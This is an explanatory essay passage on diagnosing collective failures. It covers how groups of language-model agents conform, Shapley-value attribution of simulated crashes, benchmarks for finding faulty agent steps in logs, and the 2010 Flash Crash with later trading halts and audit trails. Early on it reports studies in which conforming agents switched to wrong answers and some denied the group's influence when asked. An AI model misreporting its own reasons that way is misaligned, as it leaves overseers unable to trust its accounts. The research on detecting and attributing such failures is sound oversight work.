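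Experiments on conformity are another reason for caution. In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, Weng, Chen and Wang (2025) had a model answer questions after six other agents had all given the same wrong answer. GPT-4o changed to a wrong answer on about 24% of the questions it had answered correctly alone. When the researchers asked models that had conformed to explain themselves, some acknowledged the group's influence and others denied it. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) points out that a model crediting its choice to "Bayesian reasoning" may only be repeating the language of scientific texts from its training.

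Private questions can still reveal what public messages hide. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), agents that privately disagreed often went along with the group in conversation. The researchers also asked them privately what share of agents disagreed with the apparent consensus. When the true figure was 80%, their guesses were 14 to 38 percentage points too low. An overseer who wants to know what a group thinks should therefore ask each agent separately for its own view and count the answers, rather than rely on any one agent's impression of the group.

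The researchers learned the most about the naming game by giving the same model different memories and recording what it chose, rather than by asking for its reasons. They found that mirror-image histories led to different choices. The greatest advantage language models offer over ants or people is that an investigator can present exactly the same history thousands of times, change one entry, and see whether the choice changes.

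### Does an artificial game show anything about real systems?

One objection is that the agents agree only because they earn points for it. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) criticises experiments that write the agents' stakes into the prompt, since these cannot show what agents would care about otherwise. The points make the agreement unsurprising, but they don't explain the collective bias, because a match on Q earned as many points as a match on M.

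Anagnou and Salge also hold that a shared habit counts as a norm only if similar groups can end up with different habits, as some countries drive on the left and others on the right. They call it social scaffolding if every group ends up with the same habit. By this standard, the letter that Claude populations chose could be a norm, but the word that a large GPT-4o population always chooses could not. The second case is easier for an overseer because the outcome is predictable.

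The game's setting is also unrealistic, because real agents rarely meet at random and they exchange more than single words. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026), each of 16 agents played only with three fixed neighbours, and some populations split into groups with different conventions. When Flint and colleagues let agents add short justifications to their choices, collective bias still appeared and grew with population size, but they have not yet established whether preferences also reverse in this version. *Physics of Agents* (Zou, 2026) studied more than 10,000 communities of agents that exchanged messages about mathematics questions and political statements. Discussion made the groups more accurate in mathematics but often moved their political opinions to the right. A model similar to the one for magnets predicted, from the initial opinions alone, how opinions would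 develop, which suggests that such regularities also occur outside games about letters.

The objection that the agents are nearly identical is harder to answer. Every population in the naming game consisted of copies of one model, so every agent shared any quirk in how that model responds to its memories. In a mixed population, opposite quirks might cancel out, or the most common model's bias might determine the convention for the whole group. The results therefore apply best to a company that runs thousands of copies of one model, and are much weaker evidence about a market where agents from many companies interact.

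## Simulated crashes: dividing the cause of a collective event among agents

Every agent in the naming game was a copy of the same model, so there was little point in asking which one caused a convention. People do ask who caused a market crash, and some agents may have contributed far more than others. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (Tang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to divide the cause among agents. The researchers let language-model agents act in a simulated economy, stock market or social network until an extreme event occurs. They then rerun the simulation many times, replacing some of the agents' actions with safe ones, to calculate how much each action contributed to the final risk.

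| | Economy | Stock market | Social network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Average steps before the event | 34 | 27 | 21 |
| Choices at each step | Whether to work, how much to consume | Buy, sell or hold each of ten indices | Whether to post; like, dislike or ignore posts |
| Risk | Unpredictability of inflation | Unpredictability of returns | Variance of the agents' opinions |
| Safe action | Work and consume at a rate of 80% | Hold | Do nothing |

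In the economy and the market, the simulation updates the risk at each step:

new risk = 0.94 × old risk + 0.06 × (latest forecast error)²

The forecast assumes that inflation, or the market's return, will stay the same as in the previous step. An extreme event occurs when the risk first exceeds a threshold chosen by experts.

### The Shapley value of an action

An action here is what one agent does at one step. Let v(S) be the final risk when the actions in the set S happen as recorded and safe actions replace all the others, minus the risk of an entirely safe run. The share of action a is then

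sum, over every set S without a, of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with a) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of actions and |S| is the number in S. This is the average amount that the action adds to the risk, taken over every order in which one could restore the recorded actions to a safe run. An action that reduces the risk gets a negative share.

Lloyd Shapley introduced this formula in 1953 to divide the winnings of a game among its players. It gives the only division that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, actions with the same effects get the same share, an action that never changes the risk gets nothing, and if we combine two measures of risk, the shares combine in the same way. SHAP, a method for scoring a model's inputs, uses the same idea.

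Suppose agents A and B can each sell or hold. The risk is 0 if neither sells, 1 if only one sells, and 10 if both do. If we start with both holding and restore A's sale first, it adds 1 to the risk, and B's then adds 9. In the opposite order, B's sale adds 1 and A's adds 9. Each sale adds 5 on average across the two orders, so each agent's share of the risk is 5.

However, stopping either sale would have reduced the risk from 10 to 1, a drop of 9. The two drops add up to 18, more than the total risk, so they cannot serve as shares. An agent's share also does not measure how much stopping that agent would reduce the risk, as two variations on the example show.

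| | Risk if one sells | Risk if both sell | Share of each | Drop from stopping one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sales reinforce each other | 1 | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| The sales simply add up | 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| One sale is enough for a crash | 10 | 10 | 5 | 0 |

An overseer who wants to prevent the next crash needs the last column. The shares are identical in the first and third cases, but the overseer only has to stop one agent in the first and must stop both in the third.

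Neither number shows who is to blame. If A were a pension fund selling to pay pensions and B a trader selling to start a panic, swapping their motives would leave every number in the table unchanged. Blame depends on what each of them knew, what else they could have done and what duties they had. The formula also divides the risk only among the listed actions, so it assigns no share to an exchange that could have paused trading or to a person who told an agent to trade recklessly.

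### Estimating the shares from 1,000 random orders

Ten agents acting over 34 steps take 340 actions, which gives about 10^102 possible sets of actions. That is too many to simulate, so Tang and colleagues draw 1,000 random orders of the actions. For each order, they start from an entirely safe run, restore the recorded actions one at a time, and rerun the simulation after each. Explaining one event still takes 340,000 reruns, but they need fairly little computation because every action is either recorded or safe, so they can be run without using a language model to generate actions.

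The estimates were checked on simulations with four agents and five steps. These have twenty actions, which form only about a million possible sets, so the exact shares can be calculated. With 1,000 orders, the cosine similarity between the estimated and exact shares was between 0.991 and 0.999, depending on the model and the simulation. A value of 1 would mean that the estimated shares were perfectly proportional to the exact ones.

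This is a good result for 20 actions. However, they again used 1,000 orders for the events they went on to explain, which averaged about 270 to 410 actions, so the check does not establish how accurate the shares for those events are. Cosine similarity also depends mostly on the largest shares, so the ranking of minor contributors could be much less reliable.

### When the risk arose, and who and what carried it

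Tang and colleagues analysed five extreme events for each of five models in each simulation, or 75 events in total. The models, which included GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Claude 3 Haiku, were small or are now well behind the best. The table gives the range of the five models' averages.

| | Economy | Stock market | Social network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the run remaining once most of the risk had formed | 46–79% | 2.5–22% | 0–2% |
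| Inequality of shares among agents | 0.46–0.61 | 0.43–0.51 | 0.33–0.40 |
| Agreement in direction among agents | 0.37–0.60 | 0.25–0.35 | 0.42–0.73 |
| Inequality of shares among behaviours | 0.51–0.74 | 0.57–0.75 | 0.62–0.65 |

The first row is based on the step at which the shares of all actions so far added up to 90% of the threshold. With GPT-4o mini, the economy reached this point at around step 10 of 34, long before the measured risk crossed the threshold. In the market and the social network, the risk formed shortly before the event. Anyone who monitors only the current risk may therefore see it rise long after the actions that matter, as in the economy. The shares can't serve as an early warning either, because calculating them requires knowing how the run ended.

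The inequality figures are Gini coefficients, which are 0 if all shares are equal and approach 1 if one agent has everything. Tang and colleagues conclude that a small subset of agents typically drives an extreme event. The figures are weaker evidence for this than they seem. Among ten agents, a coefficient of 0.5 could mean that one agent has 60% of the total and the others share the rest equally, or that five agents have equal shares and five have none. The calculation also ignores the sign of each share, so an agent that did a lot to calm the market counts towards concentration in the same way as one that disrupted it. In one market run, the agent with the highest share had instructions to invest for the short term, while a low-risk agent had a long-term strategy.

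The figures in the third row would be 1 if all agents always pushed the risk in the same direction, and about 0.25 on average if ten agents pushed equally hard in random directions. The market's figures are hardly above 0.25, so they give little support to Tang and colleagues' conclusion that agents tend to push the same way. The evidence is better for the economy and for the social network, where 20 agents would score about 0.18 by chance.

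In the economy and the market, agents with larger total shares also had shares that varied more from step to step. This is partly to be expected, because shares that are all close to zero cannot vary much.

For the last row, they sorted actions into types, such as working and consuming little, trading a particular index, or posting while disliking someone else's post. A few types accounted for most of the risk. This can help a designer decide what to restrict, but each total covers every occurrence of a behaviour, so a very common behaviour can rank high even if each instance adds little.

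All 75 runs ended in an extreme event, so there are no calm runs for comparison, and it is hard to know whether concentrated risk leads to crashes or is just as common on ordinary days.

### What the method assumes

The reruns explain what happened in a simulator, and they apply to a real market only as far as the simulator behaves like one. Nobody can rerun a real crash, so investigators have to work from trading records.

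Even within the simulator, the agents cannot react when a rerun removes a sale. Every other recorded action in the set goes ahead as before, including sales that agents made only because the price had fallen. Suppose B in the example sold because it saw A sell. Stopping A would then have prevented both sales and removed the whole risk of 10, but in the reruns B sells anyway and the risk falls only to 1. If B could react, the shares would be 5.5 for A and 4.5 for B. The difference could be much larger in a panic where one sale sets off hundreds, which is the kind of event such a method should explain.

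Fixed actions can also produce runs that make little sense, where an agent may have to sell shares it never bought in that run. Zhu and colleagues raised a similar objection to SHAP, that many combinations of a system's parts are meaningless. Safe actions only partly solve this problem, because they replace the removed actions without making the remaining ones consistent with each other.

The shares also depend on which action is chosen as safe. In the market the safe action is to hold, so an agent that holds always gets a share of zero. If a crash happened because the usual buyers stopped buying, the method would assign them no share of it. In the economy the safe action is to work and consume at a rate of 80%, so an agent that does this also gets zero, but it could get a substantial share if the experts had chosen 50% instead. The shares therefore measure departures from a standard that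 somebody has to justify, and people held responsible on the basis of these shares are likely to dispute that standard.

Finally, the number of reruns grows in proportion to the number of actions. A thousand agents acting over a thousand steps take a million actions, which would require a billion reruns, each of a much larger simulation. Letting agents react would also require calling a language model for their decisions. An investigator who only wants to compare agents could avoid many of these reruns by treating everything one agent did as a single item. Ten agents then need only 1,024 reruns for exact shares, although an agent's share may differ from the sum of the shares of its individual actions.

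### Does removing the highest-scoring actions reduce the risk?

Tang and colleagues tested the scores by replacing the ten highest-scoring actions with safe ones and measuring how much the final risk fell. They compared Shapley values with random scores, with scores from a language model given one of two prompts to read the log and score every action, and with a simpler measure, leave-one-out, which replaces one action at a time and records the drop in risk. In the first example, that drop was 9 for each agent. The figures below are averages over the five models.

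| How the ten actions were chosen | Economy | Stock market | Social network |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 5% | 2% | 7% |
| Model reads the log, using a list of failure types | −5% | 1% | 6% |
| Model reads the log, looking for decisive errors | 1% | −1% | 7% |
| Leave-one-out | 14% | 43% | 22% |
| Shapley values | 37% | 60% | 22% |

The language models did no better than chance. The test favours the other two methods, because it uses the same simulator and safe actions that produced their scores. Even so, it shows that the models could infer little about the combined effect of hundreds of trades from a table listing them.

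Leave-one-out did as well as Shapley values in the social network, and better in 6 of the 30 comparisons that Tang and colleagues made with three or ten actions. It needs only one rerun per action instead of a thousand, so it is a sensible first step. Its weakness is that when either of two sales alone is enough for a crash, it gives both a score of zero.

### Asking a language model to find the faulty step

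Most developers of AI agents have no simulator that can replay a failure exactly, but they do have logs. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark, Who&When, to test whether language models can read a log and name the agent and the step at fault. It contains 184 logs of teams of agents that failed to answer questions requiring web searches, files or calculations. Of these, 126 have at most ten steps. The other 58 are mostly longer, with 5 to 130 steps, and all come from a system named Magentic-One. That system has an orchestrator, so the results apply only indirectly to groups that nobody directs.

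The benchmark's correct answer is the "decisive error", which Zhang and colleagues define as the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. This definition concerns preventability and allows only one answer. If A sold before B in the first example, and a crash means a risk above 5, correcting either sale would have prevented the crash. The benchmark would name only A, because A sold first, although A and B have equal Shapley shares.

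The answers are also less certain than the definition suggests. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the logs and were unsure about 15 to 30% of their own first labels, which they then discussed until they agreed. *Artifact-to-Capability* (2026) points out that they decided by reading the logs, without rerunning a system to check that the correction would have worked. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the decisive step from the origin, the earliest step where something went wrong that led to the failure. The two can differ when agents had a later chance to recover. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) collects several experts' views of each failure instead of one correct answer, which seems more realistic for failures with several causes.

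In 2025 the best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. Models were better at identifying the agent when they were given the whole log at once, but usually better at finding the step when they went through the log step by step.

Accuracy has improved much since then. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) has a model trace how information passed from step to step, pick up to four suspects, and judge whether correcting each would have prevented the failure. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) starts from the final answer and follows handoffs and repeated content backwards to select the steps that the model should examine. *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) builds a graph of how errors may have spread and has a model propose repairs. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated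 Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) asks five current models directly. The table gives the best figure in each category, which may come from different models or methods.

| | Step, short logs | Step, long logs | Agent, short logs | Agent, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025, with GPT-4o | 25.5% | 12.3% | 54.3% | 57.0% |
| Liao and colleagues | 50.0% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 74.1% |
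| Luo and colleagues | 54.8% | 36.2% | 71.4% | 67.2% |
| Jiang and colleagues | 51.6% | 31.0% | – | – |
| Zheng and colleagues | 52.4% | 39.3% | 66.7% | 82.1% |

The rows are not strictly comparable. Luo and colleagues told the models the correct answer to each question, but Liao and colleagues did not. Zheng and colleagues' figures for long logs correspond to 11 and 23 out of 28 logs, so a few lucky guesses could noticeably change them. On all 184 logs, Luo and colleagues' best results were 46.7% for the step and 69.6% for the agent.

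Better methods explain much of the progress, since Liao and colleagues got their results with GPT-4o, the same model behind the 2025 figures. Jiang and colleagues found no clear link between a model's overall capability and how well it located errors. Some models' internal activity also seems to contain information that is missing from their answers. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of a small model, Qwen 7B, and it found the faulty step in 47.6% of the short logs, compared with at most 14.3% for the model's own answers. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, are less optimistic about using such activity directly, because they found it separated faulty steps from others only to a limited extent.

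Longer logs remain difficult. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) has 1,140 logs averaging 156 steps, and the best method that Luo and colleagues tested found the exact step in 23.6% of them. It came within five steps in 36.2%, which could still save an investigator a lot of reading.

High scores on newer benchmarks should also be read with caution. Who&When Pro contains more than 12,000 logs with inserted errors. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that in two of its systems, a classifier that judged each step's reasoning separately could find 95 to 100% of the errors. The classifier never compared a step with the rest of the log, so it could not have checked, for example, whether an agent had found the book it claimed to have found. In one system, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the inserted error, and models trained on these logs scored almost 100%. When Xu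 and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error, the trained models' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, while those of models without this training fell by at most 9.

Reading a log takes much less computation than replaying it hundreds of thousands of times, and it can use the reasons that agents wrote down, which a Shapley value does not take into account. For real groups of agents, such as the OpenAI swarm of July 2026, records may be all that investigators have. But a model's answer is only a hypothesis about what would have prevented the failure. Liao and colleagues call their last stage "counterfactual verification" and Jiang and colleagues speak of "interventions", but in both cases a model assesses the repair without rerunning the system. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether correcting the steps they identify makes the task succeed. Where a system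 can be rerun, a developer could use the log to choose a few suspect steps, correct each in turn, and let the agents continue from there. This would take several runs per step, since agents may act differently each time, but it would directly test whether the correction prevents the failure once the other agents have reacted to it.

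## The stock market crash of 6 May 2010: explanation after the event

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within half an hour, an event now known as the Flash Crash. At its lowest, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of thirty large companies, was nearly 1,000 points, or about 9%, below the previous day's close. Investors were already worried about government debt in Europe, but no news explains why prices fell so far at 2:45 p.m. and then came back. Investigators had only the records that traders and exchanges had kept, whereas Tang and colleagues could rerun a simulation to calculate Shapley shares.

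The fall began in the E-Mini S&P 500, a futures contract. A futures contract is an agreement to trade something on a later date at a price fixed now. One E-Mini is worth $50 times the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, so when the index is at 1,100, one contract represents $55,000 of shares. An investor who owns shares and fears a fall can sell E-Minis instead of the shares.

Liquidity is how easily people can trade large amounts without moving the price much. It depends on the orders waiting at the exchange. Suppose buyers are waiting to take 500 contracts at 1,100 and another 500 at 1,099. Someone who sells 800 at once pushes the price down to 1,099. If buyers want only 50 contracts at each one-point step, the same sale pushes the price down to 1,085.

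High-frequency traders are firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. They hold few contracts at any time and usually end the day with almost none. On a normal day they provide much of the market's liquidity, but most have no duty to keep providing it.

### From 2:32 to 3:00 p.m.

The main official account is the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010), written jointly by the staffs of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares. Times given are New York time.

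| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency traders, who had been buying, sell about 2,000 contracts; the E-Mini falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | They trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings |
| 2:45:28 | The futures exchange automatically pauses the E-Mini for five seconds, with the price at 1,056 |
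| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the E-Mini begins to recover |
| 2:47 | The Dow reaches its lowest point |
| 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

Some individual shares moved far more than the index. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., over 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. According to CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, Procter & Gamble sold for $39.37 at 2:47:15, down from about $60 shortly before. The consulting firm Accenture, which had been at about $40, sold for one cent at 2:47:54. By the time of the Accenture trade, the futures had been rising for more than two minutes.

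That evening the exchanges cancelled trades made at prices more than 60% away from the earlier price. They chose this limit after the crash, and people who had sold at 59% below the earlier price kept their losses. In September the SEC approved clearer rules for cancelling trades.

### The regulators' explanation

By 2:30 p.m. the market was already fragile. Unfilled orders to buy E-Minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion. A company then began selling E-Minis as a hedge, to protect the value of shares it owned. The joint report did not name the company, but journalists soon identified it as Waddell & Reed.

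The company's program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or how quickly the sale went. On 6 May it sold 75,000 contracts in about twenty minutes. Earlier in the year, the company had taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts in a sale of similar size, when it paid more attention to price and time.

The 9% rule made the program's sales depend on what other traders did with the contracts it sold. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would try to sell about 900 in the next. If high-frequency traders then bought those 900 and resold them to one another so often that volume rose to 50,000, the program would try to sell 4,500, although no new investor wanted to buy. The joint report calls this rapid reselling a "hot-potato" effect. Trading volume, like the ants' pheromone, was a trace of past activity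 that prompted more activity. Here the trace was misleading, because high volume looked like high liquidity. By 2:45:28 there were orders to buy only about a thousand contracts, less than 1% of the morning's level.

The fall reached the stock market through arbitrage, which means profiting from price differences between markets. When E-Mini futures became cheaper than the shares they represent, arbitrageurs bought the futures and sold the shares. Then, at about 2:45, many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares switched off their programs or offered much worse prices. Some programs had paused automatically after unusual price movements so that staff could check the data. Some firms were near their risk limits, and some feared exchanges would later cancel their trades. Without these firms' usual offers, orders to sell were matched with "stub quotes", offers to buy for as little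 as one cent that firms had posted only because the rules required them to quote a price.

Each firm had a sensible reason to stop trading, but the stock market broke down because so many stopped separately. In the futures market, trading paused for everyone at once for five seconds, and the price recovered. The New York Stock Exchange could slow trading in a share, but other exchanges didn't have to do the same. According to CME Group, it slowed trading in Procter & Gamble at 2:45:52, after which orders went to exchanges with perhaps fewer buyers and the price kept falling. CME Group had an interest in showing that the trouble arose outside its own market, but the joint report also describes a separate loss of liquidity in individual shares.

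In *Crash Cart* (2010), Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, concluded from the report that there was "no one culprit". Many readers drew the simpler conclusion that one clumsy seller had crashed the market.

### How much did one sale matter?

CME Group responded to the report the next day, saying that the sale made up less than 9% of E-Mini trading while it lasted and that more than half of it took place while prices were rising. The report's figures support the second point, since the program had sold only about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts by the time of the pause.

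The same figures also show why regulators gave the sale so much weight. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors who were reducing their holdings sold over 80,000 contracts net, while those who were adding to theirs bought about 50,000. Without the large seller's 35,000 contracts, the shortage of buyers becomes a small surplus. But this holds only if everyone else would have traded as they did, which is hard to believe of people watching prices fall. Removing 35,000 contracts sold by a hundred smaller investors would also produce a surplus. The program was probably an important part of the cause, but this evidence doesn't justify calling it the sole cause. Its programmer could have slowed the selling by setting a minimum price.

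Four economists with access to the CFTC's data studied what high-frequency traders had done. The data identified the account behind every E-Mini trade on 6 May and the three days before. Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) concluded in *The Flash Crash* that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash, but made it worse by how they responded to the unusual selling. In the published version (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues report that these firms did not change their trading pattern when prices fell.

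These findings are compatible. The programs traded as they did every day, buying a little, keeping their positions small and selling quickly if the price moved against them. This is fine when enough long-term buyers are waiting. On 6 May there were too few, so the fast traders, behaving as usual, passed the contracts from one to the next. A monitor that compared each firm with its own past behaviour would probably not have raised an alarm.

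Kyle (2014), in *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, adds that these traders' holdings were too small to have caused or prevented the crash. They had built up only about 3,300 contracts by 2:41, compared with a sale of 75,000. In Kyle's account, their main effect was to raise trading volume, which sped up the selling program.

Menkveld and Yueshen, in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, argue that the breakdown of arbitrage made the markets fragile. Arbitrageurs normally connect buyers in one market with sellers in another. When they stop, each market has only its own buyers. The joint report has a different emphasis, treating arbitrage mostly as the channel through which the fall spread. The two accounts can both be true at different moments, since arbitrageurs first carried the selling from one market to another and later withdrew.

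Researchers also disagree about whether anyone could have seen the crash coming. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara reported in 2011 that their measure of one-sided trading had been unusually high for at least an hour beforehand. Andersen and Bondarenko recalculated it and found that it peaked after the crash. An overseer relying on the measure might therefore have received the warning too late.

### Navinder Sarao's cancelled orders

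In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-Minis from his parents' house in west London. The joint report had not mentioned him. A private trader who had studied the order data had reported him to the CFTC.

Prosecutors accused Sarao of *spoofing*, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them before anyone can accept them. His program placed large sell orders a few steps above the current price and moved them whenever the price moved, so they stayed visible but were unlikely to be filled. Other traders saw what looked like many waiting sellers and lowered their own prices. On 6 May he ran the program for more than two hours, with orders worth $170–200 million, and changed or replaced them over 19,000 times. At times they made up a fifth to more than a quarter of all waiting orders to sell E-Minis. He switched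 the program off at about 2:40, just before the steepest part of the fall.

Navinder Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to wire fraud and spoofing, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to the time he had already served and a year of home confinement. His guilty plea does not establish how much he contributed to the crash, because the offence of spoofing depends on what a trader intends to do with an order, and prosecutors don't need to prove that a crash followed. The CFTC claimed only that he contributed to the imbalance in orders that preceded the crash. He had used similar methods on many other days without a crash. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin simulated the effect of his orders in a 2017 study and found it highly unlikely that the orders caused the crash. They considered a large sale in an already unsettled market enough to cause it.

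So the names attached to the crash answer separate questions, and each answer points to someone different who could have acted.

| Question | Best-supported answer | Who could have changed it |
|---|---|---|
| What started the fall? | A very large sale, without a price limit, in a market short of buyers | The fund company and its broker |
| What made it so deep? | Rapid reselling of futures, then the withdrawal of firms that trade shares | The exchanges, by pausing trading everywhere at once |
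| Who broke a rule? | Sarao | The futures exchange and the CFTC, by stopping his orders sooner |

The seller had broken no rule and the fast traders had mostly behaved as usual, which left only Sarao to prosecute, though his part in the fall was probably small. CME had questioned him about his orders as early as 2009, so the records were available, but someone had to suspect cancelled orders and look for them.

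### Why the inquiry took nearly five months

The regulators published preliminary findings within two weeks. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* reports that about 250 firms had traded E-Minis between 2 and 3 p.m., and that the regulators had identified one that made only sales between 2:32 and 2:51. By early July, CFTC staff had analysed the waiting orders in the E-Mini second by second, which they could do fairly quickly because all of these orders went through one exchange.

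Share trading was much harder to reconstruct because it took place on many exchanges and private venues, each with its own records. The SEC's *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012), the rule later adopted to address this problem, describes how SEC staff wanted to rebuild the lists of waiting orders for thousands of shares. The existing records let the staff link trades in a share across venues, but the staff could not reliably remove duplicate orders or put events from different sources in the right sequence. Some exchanges could not supply their order books at all.

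Staff combined more than 5.3 billion records from the four exchanges that could supply them. Testing even a small change to the merging method took a lot of computing time. The reconstruction took nearly five months and covered an estimated 90% of the day's activity.

The explanation depended on whether buyers had disappeared first from the futures market or from the stock market, and nobody could tell which until staff had comparable data for shares. The reconstruction showed that liquidity fell first in the E-Mini futures market. If it had fallen first in the stock market, a sale of futures would be unlikely to have started the crash.

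Investigators also had trouble identifying customers, because exchange records usually named only the broker who handled an order. A separate system could supply customers' names, but only for completed trades, and it gave the date of each trade without the time. Its records were therefore nearly useless for studying a crash that lasted minutes, and they could not reveal spoofing because they left out cancelled orders. The same customer could also appear under different names at different brokers.

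Trading records do not show why a firm stopped trading. Staff learned about the data checks, the risk limits and the fear that trades would be cancelled by interviewing the firms.

### Pauses that work without a diagnosis

The exchange's program that paused the E-Mini at 2:45:28 checked for chains of stop orders, which are instructions to sell automatically once the price falls to a certain level. Each such sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next. If a chain would carry the price beyond a set range, the program stopped trading for a few seconds so that people and programs could place new orders to buy. The program had no information about Waddell & Reed or Sarao.

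Prices began to recover as soon as trading resumed, which is good evidence that the pause helped, though a single case cannot show that prices would have kept falling without it. The exchange has since added a trigger that doesn't depend on stop orders. According to CME Group's *Velocity Logic*, trading stops when the price moves more than a set number of steps within a set time. Futures Fundamentals' *Market Protections of an Electronic Trade* describes another check, price banding, which rejects individual orders priced too far from the current price.

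In June 2010 regulators began a trial in which trading in a share stopped on every exchange if its price moved 10% within five minutes. Since 2013 a more careful version, called Limit Up–Limit Down, has prevented extreme trades by forbidding any trade more than a certain percentage above or below the share's average price over the last five minutes. The limit is 5% for most large companies, and it is wider for smaller companies, for very cheap shares and at some times of day.

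If a large company's share has been trading at $40, nobody may sell it below $38. If the lowest offer to sell falls to $38, buyers have 15 seconds to take up the offers at that price. If they don't, the share's home exchange pauses trading in it for five minutes, and all other exchanges must do the same. Accenture shares could not have sold for one cent under this rule.

The average follows the price, so the rule stops sudden falls but not steady ones. A share that loses 1% a minute is only about 2.5% below its five-minute average if trades are evenly spread. It could fall by almost 10% in ten minutes without triggering a trading pause.

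A third set of rules covers the whole market. In 2010 these would have halted trading only if the Dow had fallen 10%, which it did not. They now apply to falls in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close. All US stock exchanges stop for 15 minutes after a 7% fall and again after a 13% fall, unless it is late in the day. After a 20% fall, they close until the next morning.

Later episodes support the idea of pausing trading more than they support some of the designs for doing so. In March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread, the S&P 500 fell by 7% on four days. Trading stopped and resumed each time, and the fall did not reach 13% on any of those days. Because investors were responding to real bad news, a return to the old price would have been the wrong test of whether the pauses worked.

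Trading halts worked much worse in China in January 2016. Its exchanges paused trading after a 5% fall and closed for the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January the market fell 5% soon after opening, and reached 7% within a few minutes of trading resuming. Investors who expected the market to close had a good reason to sell before it did. Regulators abandoned the rule after four days of trading. Much of the harm probably came from setting the two thresholds only two percentage points apart, compared with six between the first two thresholds in the US rules.

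On 24 August 2015, trading was paused 1,278 times in 471 US shares and funds, according to SEC staff. Most of the pauses were in exchange-traded funds, which hold a collection of shares and trade like a share themselves. Arbitrageurs normally keep a fund's price close to the value of what it holds. But each security was paused separately, so a fund could trade while some of its shares were paused or had not yet opened. Arbitrageurs then could not calculate the value of the fund's holdings or hedge their purchases, and some funds' prices fell far below that value. Exchanges later changed how they reopen a paused security to make another immediate pause less likely.

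The safeguard can also malfunction. In June 2024 a software problem caused wrong price limits to be published, which paused trading in about 40 stocks. Some shares of Berkshire Hathaway traded at about $185 instead of more than $600,000, and the New York Stock Exchange cancelled the trades.

### The consolidated audit trail

A trading pause gives people time to respond, but anyone deciding whether to change the rules or whom to charge needs a record of what happened. On 26 May 2010, less than three weeks after the crash, the SEC proposed a single record of the US stock and options markets. It adopted the plan as Rule 613 in July 2012, by three votes to two (Bloomberg Law, *SEC Adopts Rule for Consolidated Audit Trail*, 2012).

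The consolidated audit trail records every order from when a customer places it through any changes, transfers between brokers, and cancellation or execution. It gives each customer one code across all brokers and requires firms to synchronise their clocks. These were the main things missing in 2010. The SEC first wanted the data in real time, but the final rule let firms report by eight o'clock the next morning. Regulators can therefore use the audit trail to diagnose a crash afterwards, but not to stop one in progress.

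It took much longer to build than anyone had planned, and the cost figures have varied widely.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| SEC's 2010 estimate for building a real-time system from scratch | about $4 billion |
| Operating costs as estimated in 2016 | $55.8 million |
| Spent on building it by 2025 | over $500 million |
| Original budget for 2025 | over $248 million |
| Budget for 2026 | about $156 million |

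The operating estimate and the two budgets come from PolicyRisk's *SEC Probes Audit Trails* (2026). The building cost comes from Accounting Today's *SEC reduces cost of consolidated audit trail*. The SEC dropped its $4 billion figure in 2012 because the final rule let exchanges build on existing systems.

The exchanges ran the audit trail jointly, and a funding plan that the SEC approved in 2023 divided the cost between them and the brokers. The trading firm Citadel Securities and an industry association sued, and a federal court struck the plan down in July 2025. Bloomberg Law's *SEC to Reduce Audit Trail Funding Costs After Citadel Court Win* (2025) reports that the court suspended its ruling to give the SEC time for an economic analysis. Brokers are still paying, and the Federal Register's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, Inc.; Notice of Filing*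 (2026) sets out a fee to cover the costs from May to December 2026.

The other long dispute is about privacy, since a database of every investor's orders is an obvious target for thieves. According to PolicyRisk's *SEC Approves Tamer Stock Audit Trail for Privacy*, in January 2026 the SEC approved a change that ended the reporting of names, addresses and birth years and required the deletion of customer data already stored. Investigators can still follow one customer's orders by code, and then ask the broker for the name. This seems a reasonable compromise, because investigators reconstructing a crash need to know that two orders came from the same person long before they need to know who that person is.

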